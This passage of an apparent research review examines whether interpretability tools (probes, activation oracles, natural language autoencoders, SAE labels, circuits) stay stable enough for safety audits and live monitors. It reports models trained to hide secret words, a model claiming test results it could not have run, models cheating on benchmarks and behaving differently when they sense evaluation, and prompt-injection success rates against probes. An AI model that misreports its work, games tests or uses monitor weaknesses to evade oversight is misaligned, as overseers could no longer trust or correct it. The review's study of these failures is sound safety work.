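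To test the effect of the labels, Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes on chunk labels and on whole-session labels. They measured AUROC only over false alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is still guessing. With one of the three training settings, the results were:

| Training labels | Harmful requests | Harmful assistance from the model | Whole sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
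| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

The other two settings showed the same pattern. A probe can therefore be very good at detecting that a session contains harm but poor at finding where, so an auditor who wants to know which step went wrong should not rely on a high score for whole sessions.

With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless validation sessions, the final probe found 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3. The comparison favours the probe because the same labelling process produced its training labels and the test labels. In harmful sessions, the probe also flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in sessions with no harm. Many of these flagged chunks seemed harmful when the researchers inspected them, so some of the labels may be wrong.

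Using the same threshold on data from different sources gave very different error rates:

| Source of the sessions | Harmful sessions detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI's automated attacks | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Real deployments | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data supplier | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan, a security company | 89.8% | 19.3% |

The training data included all four sources, so these differences did not come from an entirely new kind of input. The Gray Swan false alarm rate is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 points. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate collection, the probe flagged only 0.56%.

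Both the probes and the language models also became less accurate at detection as more text preceded a chunk. Only 29 of the sessions in this comparison had more than 128,000 tokens before a chunk, and later parts of a session also differ in content, so length may not be the cause. These tests all used ordinary or recorded inputs, so they do not show how well a probe would work against someone deliberately trying to evade it.

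## Explanations in words: activation verbalizers and self-explanations

Unlike a probe, which outputs a number for one fixed question, an activation verbalizer outputs sentences, and many verbalizers let the auditor choose the question. The output can therefore change when either the target model's input text or the auditor's question changes.

Rewording the question is the cleaner test because the verbalizer receives the same activation each time. If two questions mean the same thing but get conflicting answers, the conflict comes from the verbalizer, not from a change in the model's computation.

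### How verbalizers turn activations into sentences

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed a verbalizer that takes any question. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the target model with extra training. Using one takes four steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and record its activations $v_1, \ldots, v_K$ at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, $K$ placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
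3. After the oracle's second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \dfrac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$

4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, so only the direction of $v_i$ affects the result. If $h_i$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, a $v_i$ of either (0, 20) or (0, 2) gives (3, 9). An edit to the text can therefore change the answer only if it changes the activation's direction, as typos do near the misspelled word.

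The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the tokens before or after the recorded ones. Karvonen and colleagues then tested it on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For each test, they wrote two questions, used separate prompts to choose the better one, and reported only its results, so we can't tell how much worse the other question did.

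Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) take no question. As Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains, an NLA is a pair of networks. A verbalizer reads an activation $h$ and writes a short English text $z$, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$ alone. After a warm-up on explanations that another language model wrote, training minimises the average of

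$1 - \cos(\text{AR}(z), h)$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\cos$ is cosine similarity.

Denamganaï proves that a good reconstruction score cannot guarantee trustworthy text. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "trademark" whenever it meant copyright, and "copyright" whenever it meant trademark. If the reconstructor reversed the swap before rebuilding the activation, the score would not change, but readers would be misled. The warm-up makes such a code less likely because it starts the pair off in ordinary English. But reconstruction can still be good when the text is poor. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an NLA off with implausible explanations. This NLA accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, close to the standard version's 70%, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version.

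### Rewording the question

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions put to two older verbalizers built from Llama 3.1 8B. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), an earlier form of the Activation Oracle, receives the activations of every token. Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into a copy of the model that has had no extra training. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text, and each had four rewordings.

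On average, accuracy fell by 0.044 for LIT and 0.014 for Patchscopes. Patchscopes lost a larger share of its correct answers, about 15% compared with about 7% for LIT, because its average accuracy at the tested layer was only about 0.10, compared with 0.61 for LIT. Individual answers can also change in ways these averages don't show. For example, LIT's answer was the fifty-cent coin when asked for New Zealand's "official currency", but correctly the New Zealand dollar when asked for its "monetary unit".

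The largest fall, of up to 60%, came on questions about which country a food comes from. This must be a relative fall, because LIT's accuracy on this task was only 0.30 at that layer, and a 60% fall would leave it at 0.12. It occurred when the prompt was reworded to "The birthplace of", followed by the activation. Valencia would be a reasonable answer for paella, but the test accepted only "Spain", so some of the fall may come from a change in the question's meaning. The size of the edit is unclear because the paper gives the original wording as "The country of origin for" in one place and "The birthplace of origin for" in another.

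Leading questions did more damage, especially to LIT. When the prompt stated that New Zealand's currency must be the shekel, LIT's output agreed. An auditor who asks "Is the model hiding its real goal?" may be leading the verbalizer in a similar way.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, found much less sensitivity to prompt wording. Their verbalizer labels an SAE feature by taking the direction that the feature adds to the reconstructed activation and completing a sentence such as "The target concept is:". Across five wordings of the prompt, the results agreed with existing labels for 52.2% to 53.7% of features in one set of 1,000, 54.4% to 56.1% in another, and 78.0% to 81.5% in a set of 200. The range in the smallest set amounts to seven features, which could easily be chance.

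The studies varied the wording at different stages, which probably matters more than the choice of verbalizer. Meng and colleagues trained a separate verbalizer with each wording and tested it with that same wording, so their result shows that developers can choose among several training prompts without much loss. Li and colleagues changed the wording only after training, as an auditor would. A fair comparison would require training SAEVerbalizer with one wording and testing it with the other four.

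The prompts also differ in how much they reveal about the answer. SAEVerbalizer's prompt is the same for every feature and contains no clue, whereas a question about a currency indicates what kind of answer is expected. Changing "currency" to "legal tender" can therefore alter the task in a way that changing "The target concept is" to "The intervention represents" does not. The studies also used different scoring rules. Li and colleagues looked for the exact answer in the first 20 tokens, while Meng and colleagues accepted any label with a related meaning.

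### Deciding whether two explanations agree

Comparing the words of two explanations is a poor way to compare their meanings. The table compares three explanations with "The user wants a refund for a cancelled flight."

| Second explanation | Jaccard index of the words | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone whose plane trip fell through is asking for money back." | 0.06 | Same meaning |
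| "The user is annoyed but polite." | 0.17 | Different, but both can be true |
| "The user wants a refund for a delayed flight." | 0.78 | Contradictory |

The explanation that shares the most words with the original is the only one that contradicts it. An activation also holds many facts, so two verbalizer answers can differ without contradicting each other, as when one mentions the refund and the other mentions the user's mood. A stability score should therefore count omissions separately from contradictions.

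Scoring an output by searching it for the expected answer works for short facts, but it can count accidental matches as correct. Li and colleagues found a case in which Patchscopes scored a point because the answer appeared inside a longer word.

Meng and colleagues had a language model judge each pair of labels. It answered "yes" if the labels were synonyms, overlapped strongly or had a strong direct association, or if one included the other. Their agreement score is the percentage of "yes" answers. These criteria work well for labels that express a similar idea in different words, such as "forever" and "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but they could also count "trademark" and "copyright" as a match.

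A stricter method uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence must be true if another is. Two explanations count as having the same meaning if each entails the other. Denamganaï used this test together with a judge to check paraphrases, but found the entailment model unreliable for small factual changes. In one case, the model gave a 97.6% probability that a description of a "reality-shifting" adventure entailed the same description with "time-traveling" instead.

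Judges are also unstable. When Denamganaï showed a judge two true descriptions in both orders and asked which was correct, the judge chose the same one only 28% of the time. It tended to prefer whichever came first, so Denamganaï accepted a verdict only if the judge gave it in both orders.

### Changing the text that the model reads

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words. They then recorded activations in five situations, as the models gave a hint, responded to a demand for the word, wrote a fixed text, thought about the word and answered an unrelated request. An ordinary oracle named the hidden word 93% of the time when models trained to be cooperative gave a hint. It also did well when they responded to a demand, wrote the fixed text or thought about the word. Models trained to refuse were harder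 to read.

These situations differ much more than paraphrases do, and they require different computations. A model answering an unrelated request may not be using the hidden word, so an oracle that doesn't mention it may be right. Estimating stability under ordinary rewording would take several versions of the same request for a hint.

An oracle's accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B on the secret-word task. It was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the model, and 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through. Auditors who ask the same question about the same text could therefore get different answers if they read different layers.

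### The activation or the verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer is a language model, so it may answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this by giving an ordinary Llama the original text and the question, but no activations. Llama's average accuracy on the six kinds of fact was 0.64, the same as LIT's. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has learned anything about the model beyond the text the model read.

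They then taught a target model facts that the verbalizer had not learned. They invented people with plausible biographies, such as a Mohammad Aziz from Pakistan who likes cricket, then shuffled the details so that he came from France. After training the target model on the shuffled biographies, they gave it the text "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and asked LIT which country the person came from. Across all people, LIT gave the country that the model had learned in 3% of cases and the original, stereotypical one in 94%. LIT's answers seem to have been based on the name, and such answers could easily stay the same however the question was worded.

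Both verbalizers scored zero on made-up names and countries, although the target model had learned between 50% and 92% of the facts, depending on the category. This result is harder to interpret because processing "My name is" followed by a name does not require the model to retrieve that person's favourite drink. The fact may therefore have been in the model's weights but not in the activation.

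Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the verbalizer had learned the invented facts and the target model had not. LIT still gave answers matching those facts in 12% to 45% of cases. Each category had at most ten possible answers, so the low end is close to chance, but the high end suggests that the verbalizer was drawing on its own knowledge.

The secret-word task gives stronger evidence that activations can matter. Without the activations, an oracle would receive identical input for all 20 words and could be right at most 5% of the time. The four oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested were right 22% to 43% of the time when they answered freely. However, training a model to hide one word may leave an unusually clear trace. The models that Karvonen and colleagues used were trained mostly on ordinary chat, which should reduce this problem.

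An oracle's training can also stop it from reporting what it detects. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a word, expecting the oracles to become specialists. For cooperative models trained only on the hiding task, an ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for those trained on models with the same secret. Linear probes could still find the word inside the specialist oracles, so the information was present but missing from their answers. An auditor who relied on such an oracle might mistake its consistent failure to report a secret for evidence that there was none.

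### How much confidence to place in an answer

Oracles answer fluently whether they are right or wrong, so an auditor needs to know how far to trust each answer. Torrielli and colleagues compared five measures of confidence on four oracles. They tested each oracle on 6,000 cases, one for each combination of 20 secret words, 100 texts and 3 questions.

A confidence measure is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To quantify this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

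$\text{ECE} = \displaystyle\sum_{b=1}^{10} \dfrac{n_b}{N} \, \lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$. They also used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. The table gives the range across the four oracles.

| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle states a number from 0 to 100 | 0.56 to 0.78 | 0.40 to 0.53 |
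| Probability of the label "very high", out of five | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.04 to 0.26 | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Probability among the 20 candidate words | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.92 to 0.96 |

One oracle's stated confidence was almost perfectly stable but contained no information about whether its answers were correct. The stated confidence was "100" almost every time, while the answers were right in 22% of cases, which gives an ECE of 0.78.

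Agreement is measured by asking the same question 20 times with some randomness. If 15 answers are "blue", the confidence is 75%. This measures the effect of random sampling, but all 20 answers could change together if the auditor reworded the question. The comparison between the methods seems robust to wording. When Torrielli and colleagues resampled the secret words, texts and questions together, the main differences kept the same direction in at least 98% of the resamples. But they had only three questions to draw from, so they could not test a wide range of wordings.

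Scoring the 20 candidate words directly also raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%. Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the candidates and were often generic words such as "secret", sometimes copied from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, the correct word scored highest among the candidates, so the oracle had information that was missing from its written answer. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no candidate list, so agreement is the safer choice in that case.

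### Telling true descriptions from close falsehoods

Denamganaï tested whether NLA explanations help a reader reject a description that is nearly right. A language model wrote short, true descriptions of about 95 real conversations for each of two target models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. It then produced up to eight false versions of each description by changing one or two claims. A judge read the NLA's explanation and tried to pick out the true description.

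Some sets of descriptions give the answer away, for example because all the false versions share a feature that the true one lacks. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with an explanation from a different conversation. If $A$ is the share of false versions that the true one outranks, and $A_0$ is that share with the wrong explanation, the gain is

$\dfrac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$

A judge that improves from 0.56 to 0.615 has a gain of about 12%.

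| What the judge read | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92% to 100% |
| NLA explanation, Gemma | about 25% |
| Activation Oracle's answer, Gemma | 19% |
| NLA explanation, Qwen | 12% |
| The 30 words the activation most directly predicts | at most 7% |

The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. They gave the right general subject but not enough reliable detail to rule out a close falsehood. The comparison puts the Activation Oracle at a disadvantage because it received only the request "Describe this text." and activations from a layer it was not trained on.

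Denamganaï also used the NLA's reconstructor as a reader, turning each description into an activation and measuring its similarity to the explanation's activation. The gain was about 18% for Qwen and at most 28% for Gemma. No significant gain remained when Denamganaï paraphrased the true description but not the false ones, so the gain had depended on wording.

In these tests, an auditor could get the answer by reading the conversation, so Denamganaï also tested a fact that the conversation does not reveal. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and the reader had to work out whether the hint had determined the answer. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. An auditor checking for one specific influence would have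 done better with the probe.

### Automatic labels for SAE features

Most SAE labels come from a language model that reads the texts on which a feature is most active and summarises what they share. Meng and colleagues checked 200 random features of Gemma 3 27B on Neuronpedia, a public website for such labels. In 155 cases, the texts shared no clear pattern. Of the other 45 labels, 23 were accurate, so 11.5% of the features had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

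They therefore filtered the labels before using them to train and test SAEVerbalizer. The next table shows how other choices affected its agreement with the filtered labels.

| Choice | Options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Five similar wordings | 52.2% to 53.7% |
| Strength of the added direction | 0.1 to 1.0 | 50.6% to 53.6% |
| Strength of the added direction | 0.01 | 18.9% |
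| Number of training examples | 1,500; 48,000 | 36.4%; 52.3% |
| Layer of Gemma 3 27B | 16; 53 | 51.0%; 26.7% |
| Size of the model, in parameters | 1 billion; 27 billion | 19.6%; 48.1% |

Wording mattered least. The comparisons between layers and between models are less direct because each layer and model has its own SAE, with different features to label. Individual labels also change more often than the table shows, because two versions of the verbalizer could each agree with the existing labels on 52% of features, but not the same 52%.

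Different methods can also give the same feature labels that are both defensible but suggest different uses. Neuronpedia's label for one feature is "guessing or asking questions", while SAEVerbalizer's label is "guess what", which fits the texts more closely. An auditor searching for features related to uncertainty might select this feature if they saw the first label but skip it if they saw the second.

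### When a model explains its own answers

Asking a model to explain its own answer requires no access to its activations. However, the request for an explanation becomes part of the same conversation as the input being explained, so rewording the request can change the model's computation as well as its explanation.

One way to test such explanations is to measure simulatability, which is how well they help a reader predict what the model will do on related inputs. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and cites the applicant's low income. A reader would predict that the model would approve the same application with a higher income, and can run the model to check. If readers predict 60% of decisions correctly without the explanations and 75% with them, the gain is 15 percentage points. To test stability, a researcher could ask for the explanation in several ways and compare the predictions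 that readers make. Two explanations with few words in common would count as equivalent if they lead to the same predictions.

Direct evidence on models' reports about themselves is discouraging. Torrielli and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues, who found that a linear model could predict from a language model's activations whether its answer was correct, while the confidence the language model stated was almost no help in predicting this. Meng and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey in which models could sometimes identify a concept researchers had added to their activations, but they were unreliable and their success depended on how the researchers asked.

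Their own experiment supports this. Before special training, Gemma 3 27B's descriptions of an added feature agreed with the existing label in only 1% to 3% of cases. After 1,500 training examples, agreement was between 36% and 74%, depending on the test set. A model can therefore learn to describe its internal states, but its reports before training are a poor guide to what its activations contain.

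Training can also make a model's reports less informative. Denamganaï cites a proof by Anwar and colleagues that, under idealised conditions, training can change how often a model expresses a belief without changing the belief. After further training, a model's explanations might no longer include a reason that still determines its answers.

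## What a tool should show before safety oversight relies on it

An interpretability tool needs to be more stable when its errors would do more harm. A researcher who follows a misleading feature label loses an afternoon. But if a company releases a model because a probe found no sign of deception, and the probe worked only on the wording in its training data, the mistake could affect millions of users.

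### What an error costs in four uses

Researchers can use active features or a verbalizer's descriptions to generate hypotheses about why a model behaved as it did, then test those hypotheses in another way. The tests should catch most wrong hypotheses, so the main harm is wasted time.

In an audit before release, the tool's output informs the decision to release a model or hold it back. False reassurance does more harm than a false alarm, because auditors will investigate an alarm but may never look again for a problem the tool missed. Auditors do have time to compare each finding with other evidence.

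A monitor for live traffic scores every request, and software may block a reply before anyone has looked at it. At high volume, even a tiny error rate produces thousands of errors. The mix of inputs also changes over time, and some users try to get past the monitor.

Developers can also use a tool to change the model, for example by adding a steering vector or removing the components of a circuit. This can affect the model's behavior on any input, including inputs unrelated to the problem the change was meant to fix. Braun and colleagues found that even steering vectors that work on average can move the model in the wrong direction on many inputs.

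### How developers use these tools

Anthropic uses interpretability before a release mainly to check whether its behavioural tests are misleading. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes an AI investigator with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The investigator read transcripts and looked for places where the NLA's descriptions of the activations differed from what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In some transcripts, the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern.

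Some of these findings depend on the NLA much more than others. In one coding session, the model reported that a new version of a game's computer opponent had won decisively in test runs, but the NLA described the tests as made up. An auditor can confirm this without trusting the NLA, because the session had no tools for running code. In a long simulated conversation with a dependent user, the NLA described the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. An auditor can't confirm that from the transcript, so it matters more whether the NLA would have produced the same description if the user had worded their messages differently.

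Anthropic reports no such test in its account of this analysis. Its monitoring had flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. The findings therefore don't show how common these patterns are in ordinary use, or whether they persisted through the rest of training. Anthropic does score how consistently the model behaves across reruns of the same or similar scenarios, but that score doesn't measure whether the NLA's descriptions are stable.

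Anthropic's researchers varied prompts when they audited an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report checking their NLA case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. These checks make the individual findings more credible, but they don't measure how often rewording a prompt changes an NLA's output.

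Interpretability staff have also helped decide when a model becomes available inside the company. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a new 24-hour period of alignment testing by a team that included interpretability staff, before Anthropic made the model available in its agentic tools.

By November 2026, Anthropic was turning the results of such investigations into a score. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that a judge rates each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treats the situation as a test. A rating of 6 or more means the readouts connect this awareness to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, and Mythos 5.1 did so on 35%. The main objection from cheema is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this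 awareness changes the model's behaviour.

The comparison between the two models also needs a baseline. The eight-point rise would mean little if a second run on the same transcripts gave 37% instead of 43%, or if rewording the scenarios changed which model scored higher. Noël found that prompt framing could reverse such comparisons, although with a different tool and much smaller models.

Even a stable explanation can describe behaviour that is unusual outside tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared agents' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but giving it an objective for the evaluation changed success rates substantially, with correct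 and incorrect objectives having opposite effects. An auditor who checks a tool only on evaluation transcripts may therefore be relying on unrepresentative behaviour.

### Results from a live safeguard

Anthropic also reports results for a product safeguard it calls prompt injection probes. These check the material an agent reads for hidden instructions before the agent acts on it. Anthropic does not say whether the probes read activations, so they may not be interpretability tools. Its reporting is still a useful model because it gives separate figures for coding, computer use and browsing, both with and without the probes.

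The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in coding tasks. The attacks came from an automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan trained on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a picture of real threats. "Thinking" means the model reasons before it replies.

| Model | Without probes | With probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
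| Fable 5.1, with thinking | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Fable 5, with thinking | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 40.30% | 37.51% | 7% |

The probes removed most of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but few of those on Sonnet 5, possibly because the attacks that work on Sonnet 5 are also hard for the probes to recognise. A developer who had tested the probes only with Opus 5 would have greatly overestimated how much they help Sonnet 5.

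The figures for Fable 5.1 also include replies from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other safeguards passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older model, and all the successful attacks were on that model's replies. A test therefore has to cover the whole system that people use, including any model that takes over. These tests also don't measure the false alarm rate, which a developer would need to know before blocking anything automatically.

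### What rules and standards ask for

Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It describes the framework as its protocols for assessing and reducing systemic risk. That summary does not mention interpretability, but it is not enough to establish what either set of rules requires.

Safety standards for road vehicles can be more specific about the evidence they require. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives 19 criteria for explanations of self-driving systems from four standards and guidance documents. One standard, ISO/PAS 8800, describes a causal chain that runs from a triggering condition, through an error in the AI, to the rest of the system. SHAP, the attribution method that studies of self-driving cars use most often, returns a ranked list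 of features. The list doesn't show which features cause which effects, so even a perfectly stable SHAP ranking could not meet the criterion based on this chain.

Priyadershi and colleagues gave each method 2 points for a criterion that its type of output satisfies, 1 for a partial match and 0 for a failure. For a stage of development with $|C|$ criteria, they calculated

$\Delta = \dfrac{\text{best score of a causal method} - \text{best score of any other method}}{2|C|}$

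Identifying hazards is scored on four criteria, for a maximum of 8 points. A structural causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which, scored 8. The best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of 62.5% of the maximum. The researchers treated causal methods as necessary when the gap was at least 30%, as it was in three of seven stages.

A tool can produce the right type of output and still get the content wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues fitted a causal model to data from 1,996 driving clips and found paths for only three of seven disturbances, such as darkness and fog, at their main significance level. Their diagnoses of a failure's cause from its later effects were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always guessed the most common cause (30.8%).

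The rubric also depends on their judgement. They scored the methods themselves and interpreted "causal" strictly, as a claim about what would happen if somebody intervened. They acknowledge that other readings of the standards would favour causal methods less.

Its first step, checking whether a tool's output could support a claim before measuring how stable that output is, is still useful for language models. A probe score can support the claim that a request resembles known attacks, but even a perfectly stable score can't show that an instruction in the second turn caused a harmful reply in the tenth. To show that, an auditor would have to intervene, for example by removing the instruction and rerunning the conversation.

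### Where interpretability fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes templates with three parts: claims, arguments and evidence. One of its seven families of evidence is "mechanistic"; others include test results, expert opinion and data from use. The table applies the three parts to a monitor.

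| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The monitor catches at least 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks |
| Argument | It catches them in tests, and live requests resemble the test requests |
| Evidence | Miss rates for each kind of input, and a comparison of test inputs with live traffic |

Stability matters to the second half of the argument. A miss rate measured on short English questions supports the claim only if live requests are also short English questions, or if the monitor works equally well on other kinds of requests. Writing out the argument in the template makes this assumption explicit but cannot show that it is true.

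Safety cases for older technologies usually assume that the system stays the same after approval. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. They recommend updating the safety case continually with results from testing and monitoring. For a product with an activation probe, that would include checking the probe on the new model, since an update can change the activations the probe reads.

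The person who makes the decision also has to understand the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that AI-generated documents can look coherent without anyone understanding them. A verbalizer's fluent account of a model carries the same risk. Barrett and colleagues propose an Understanding Basis, which justifies why the available knowledge is sufficient for the decision, and a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker sets out what she can explain herself, what she takes on trust and why, and what she does not understand.

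Suppose someone has to approve a release partly because a deception probe gave low scores. She lists the gaps in a register and records how well she understands each one and whether her decision depends on it.

| Gap in her understanding | Does the decision depend on it? | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| How the software adjusted the probe's weights | No, only the error rates matter | Record the gap and continue |
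| Whether the probe works on role-play | Yes, because users will role-play with the model | Find out, justify relying on an expert, or postpone the decision |

Barrett and colleagues also suggest testing whether decision-makers can reason about the case, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. In one test, decision-makers would receive a plausible but flawed AI-generated document. A similar test for interpretability might be to show an auditor an NLA description with one false detail and ask how she would check it.

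The researchers worked through the method for two scenarios, including one in which a fictional robotics company wants to use an AI coding agent. They wrote tests for decision-makers but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unknown whether they would lead to better decisions. The method also does not specify how stable an explanation should be, but it would make it harder to approve a release without noticing that nobody had checked the explanation's stability.

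### A proposed minimum for circuits

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. If a circuit falls short, they suggest saying that its structure may be unreliable. They describe this threshold as tentative and want the research community to discuss it.

The paper's own circuits averaged 0.56 under bootstrap resampling, so most of them would need a warning. The proposal does not cover paraphrase, because resampling never introduces a new template. A circuit built from a single template could therefore pass the proposed test easily and still change completely when the template changes.

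The bar is also stricter for small circuits. If two circuits each have $k$ edges and share $r$ of them, the index is above 0.8 only if

$\dfrac{r}{2k - r} > 0.8, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r > \dfrac{8k}{9}$

| Edges in each circuit | Shared edges needed | Edges that may differ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 33 | 30 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 889 | 111 |

In the comparison of settings on the instruction-trained Llama model, the circuits had between 3 and 33 edges. A single different edge puts a pair of circuits with nine edges or fewer below the threshold. Two random circuits that each contain 90% of a model's edges, however, would have an index of about 0.82 and pass by chance.

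An average can also hide occasional large changes. Suppose 90 of 100 resamples produce one circuit and the other ten all produce a second circuit that shares no edges with the first. The average index over all pairs is still 0.82, yet one analysis in ten would give a completely different answer. Méloux and colleagues sometimes found several separate clusters of index values for GPT-2 small, so this is a realistic concern. Plotting the whole distribution would reveal such clusters.

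The bar also does not measure faithfulness, so an auditor shouldn't rely on a circuit just because it scores above the bar. The bar is most useful for flagging circuits that need further checks.

### Criteria for each use

The following criteria are a proposal based on a synthesis of research on attributions, SAEs, circuits, probes and verbalizers. They are not an existing standard.

| Criterion | Generating hypotheses | Audit before release | Monitoring live traffic | Changing the model |
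|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated range of inputs | Keep a record of the prompts | Yes | Yes, compared with real traffic | Yes |
| Results for each kind of input | Optional | Yes | Yes, with the share of traffic | Yes, including unrelated tasks |
| Held-out kinds of variation | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resampling baseline | Rerun the tool once | Yes | Confidence interval for each error rate | Rebuild the vector or circuit from new samples |
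| Check on faithfulness | Before acting on the idea | Yes, for any claim about causes | Only if people rely on its reasons | Yes, by intervening on new inputs |
| Known failure cases | Useful to share | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retesting after model updates | Before reusing an old finding | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The stated range should be specific enough that someone can notice when an input falls outside it. "English and Spanish requests of up to 2,000 tokens, in a single turn" is better than "user requests". If the tool is a monitor, developers also need to compare this range with the traffic it receives.

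Developers should hold out whole kinds of variation for testing, as Google DeepMind did with long documents in its tests of Gemini probes. Nobody can test every kind in advance, but holding out several gives some idea of how badly the tool performs on unexpected inputs.

The resampling baseline separates the effect of an edit from the tool's ordinary variation.

A monitor has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which may not require a faithful explanation. A probe that relies on an indirect cue can do this as long as the cue continues to accompany harm, and held-out tests can show when it stops. An auditor who wants to say why a model refused a request needs a faithful explanation. She could test it by running the circuit found with one wording on prompts worded differently, and by checking whether the explanation predicts what happens when she intervenes.

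Tests of a steering vector or an edited circuit need to measure its effect on individual inputs as well as the average effect, and need to include tasks that the change was not supposed to affect.

Retesting matters because a new model may respond differently to an edit that hardly affected the old one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if it holds, an auditor could not reuse a list of harmless edits made for the older model.

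### What 300 tests without a miss can prove

Suppose a monitor catches all 300 harmful requests in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a monitor that misses one request in 200 would often get through 300 tests without a miss. If $p$ is the miss rate and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%$

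A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of tests. Had the monitor missed one request, the bound would be about 1.6%.

Variants of one request are not independent. If the monitor recognises "How do I break into this server?", it will probably recognise most rewordings too, so each one adds less information than a new request would. With $m$ variants of each request, the effective number of tests is roughly

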